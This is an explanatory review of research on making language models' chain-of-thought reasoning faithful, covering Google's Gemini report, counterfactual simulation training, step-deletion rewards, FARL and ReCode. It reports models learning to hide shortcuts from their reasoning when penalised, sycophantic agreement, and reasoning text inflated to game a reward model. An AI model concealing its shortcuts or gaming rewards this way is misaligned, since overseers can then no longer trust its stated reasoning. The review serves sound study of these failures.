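Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how rewarding or penalising the text itself can fail. In one training run, the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

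Suppose, for example, that a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a test and a penalty of 0.5 for discussing a shortcut. If it passes by taking the shortcut, it scores 0.5 when it discusses the shortcut and 1 when it doesn't, so training favours staying silent about it. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have missed the silent ones. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

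A reward based only on the answer would be the same for the open and silent versions. It would not constrain the text, whereas the accidental penalty pushed the text away from describing what the model did.

### Rewarding text that helps to predict the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its behaviour. The reader is a second language model, called the simulator. The main version of their method uses hints:

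1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without the hint.
2. The simulator reads the question with the hint, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the question without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to make the influence of the hint explicit. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
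4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

Let $x$, $r$ and $y$ be the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and let $x'$ and $y'$ be the question without the hint and the model's answer to it. If $g$ is the simulator's prediction, the reasoning counts as faithful when

$$g(x, r, y, x') = y'$$

The model can still follow hints without losing reward, as long as its text reveals their influence. It loses reward if it hides an influence or claims one that did not exist. The incentive in Google's accident was the opposite.

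On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the training raised the share of influential hints that the simulator detected in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For their main comparisons, Hase and Potts combine the detection rate $D$ and the false alarm rate $F$ into one score:

$$G = \sqrt{D\,(1 - F)}$$

This score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. A simulator given only the model's answers did not improve, so the gain came from the text.

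In one example, a woman asked whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the user suggested that she was not. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b treated this as minor and agreed, without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After the training, it argued that most people would consider it wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and gave the same answer as before. The model was no less sycophantic, but a reader could now see why it had agreed.

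The gains extended to hints that the model had not seen in training, where the score reached 81%. When the researchers left out the rewriting and selected from the model's own attempts instead, the score levelled off at about 67% and the reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, the reasoning was 133 words long, so the model did not have to write more to describe itself better.

Training worked less well for other kinds of influence. When a hint argued against an option, for example by labelling it as incorrect in a code comment, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general variations of a question, such as asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely, but the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions,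 even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on hints did not help with these variations, or vice versa.

For hints in favour of an answer, the link between text and behaviour did improve. Hase and Potts checked the text against what the model did without the hint, and the low rate of false alarms shows that the model did not simply report every hint as an influence. They did not test whether the new text helped to produce the answer. In the doughnut example, the model's agreement may have been settled before it wrote anything, but the text would still describe the influence correctly.

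### Rewarding steps that change the answer

Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding models based on the result of their deletion test. Their method, Contrastive Step Reinforcement, removes a random step from the model's reasoning during training. The model gains reward if its answer changes and loses reward if the answer stays the same.

Basu and Chakraborty tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 200 school mathematics problems. The average reward was −0.141, compared with −0.343 for GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. They describe the reward as a measure of performance on the task, but the two figures are not comparable if each is a method's own training reward, because the methods reward different things. Even on a common scale, a higher reward would not show that the steps mattered more. They did not repeat their deletion test on the trained models,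 and say future work needs to.

A second version adds a safeguard to stop the model's answers from becoming less dependent on its steps. It tracks how much the probabilities of the possible answers $y$ change when a step is missing:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(P(y \mid x, z)\,\|\,P(y \mid x, z_{-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the full reasoning and $z_{-i}$ is the reasoning without step $i$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The safeguard requires $V$ to stay above −0.05, which has no effect because $V$ can never be negative.

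The measured value of $V$ stayed at about 0.0000035 throughout training, so removing a step left the probabilities almost unchanged. By the researchers' measure, the model's answers still hardly depended on its individual steps.

The reward could also encourage the wrong behaviour, because it favours a model that is confused by any gap over one that notices a missing step and works it out again. A model could also raise its score by leaving out useful checks. Making a model depend more on its text may also make it more likely to accept errors there. In a sample of 11 models, those with higher scores on the deletion test tended to agree more often with a wrong answer that researchers had attached to the model's own reasoning, though the trend was not statistically significant.

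### Suppressing memorised answers

A model that can recall an answer may write its reasoning to fit. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) describes FARL, a method that makes the model forget such answers during reinforcement learning. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary, the researchers first plant memorised answers through fine-tuning, then combine unlearning with GRPO. The idea is that a model that can't recall the answer has to work it out.

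The loss for the unlearning task fell steadily during training, which the researchers interpret as the model forgetting the shortcuts. They also altered the models' reasoning and memories separately, and conclude that FARL makes reasoning the main source of the answer.

The falling loss supports only the first part of this account. Forgetting an answer removes one reason for the text to be empty, but the experiments with filler tokens showed that a model can also calculate an answer internally while it writes something else. To confirm that the text had become more important, researchers would have to alter it before and after training, on questions that the model could no longer answer from memory. In Basu and Chakraborty's small comparison, FARL's average reward was −0.331, almost the same as GRPO's. But they measured only reward for FARL, so their result does not show whether it strengthened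 the link between the text and the answer.

### Rewarding sound reasoning in code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *ReCode*, reward reasoning that looks sound, but only when the code works. They had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and degraded versions, for example by clarifying the logic or inserting a factual error. They trained a separate reward model to prefer the better version in each pair. During reinforcement learning, the total reward for a response is

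$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the response correctly separates the reasoning from the code. The test reward is 1 if the code passes every test. The reasoning reward lies between 0 and 1. The last term is zero if any test fails. The following invented example compares this rule with adding the three rewards.

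| Response, correctly formatted | Reasoning reward | Simple sum | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, sound reasoning | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Working code, weak reasoning | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Faulty code, convincing reasoning | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With the simple sum, a model can get nearly as much reward for convincing reasoning as for working code. When Fan and colleagues tried this, the reasoning reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while the code stopped improving. The model had learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. Under ReCode's rule, the reasoning reward grew gradually and stayed moderate as the code improved.

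ReCode raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on coding tests from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO without the reasoning reward. On one set of tests, the model trained with ReCode also gave responses 23.4% shorter than the model trained with GRPO. On a task to check whether a number is a perfect square, the ReCode model considered negative numbers at the start of its reasoning, while the GRPO model overlooked them and failed the stricter tests.

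These gains make it plausible that better reasoning led to better code, but the reward does not require the code to follow the reasoning. The reward model receives the problem and the reasoning but not the code, so it cannot detect when the code and the reasoning differ. A model that wrote sound reasoning about one method and then produced working code that used another would earn the full reward.

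The reward model is also fairly weak at distinguishing sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. On 219 pairs that Fan and colleagues had checked by hand, it picked the sound version 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ReCode's main results therefore show that the code improved, but the higher reasoning scores show only that the reward model rates the text more highly. To test whether the reasoning reward made the code depend more on the reasoning, the researchers could give the same altered plans to models trained with and without that reward and compare how often the code followed them.
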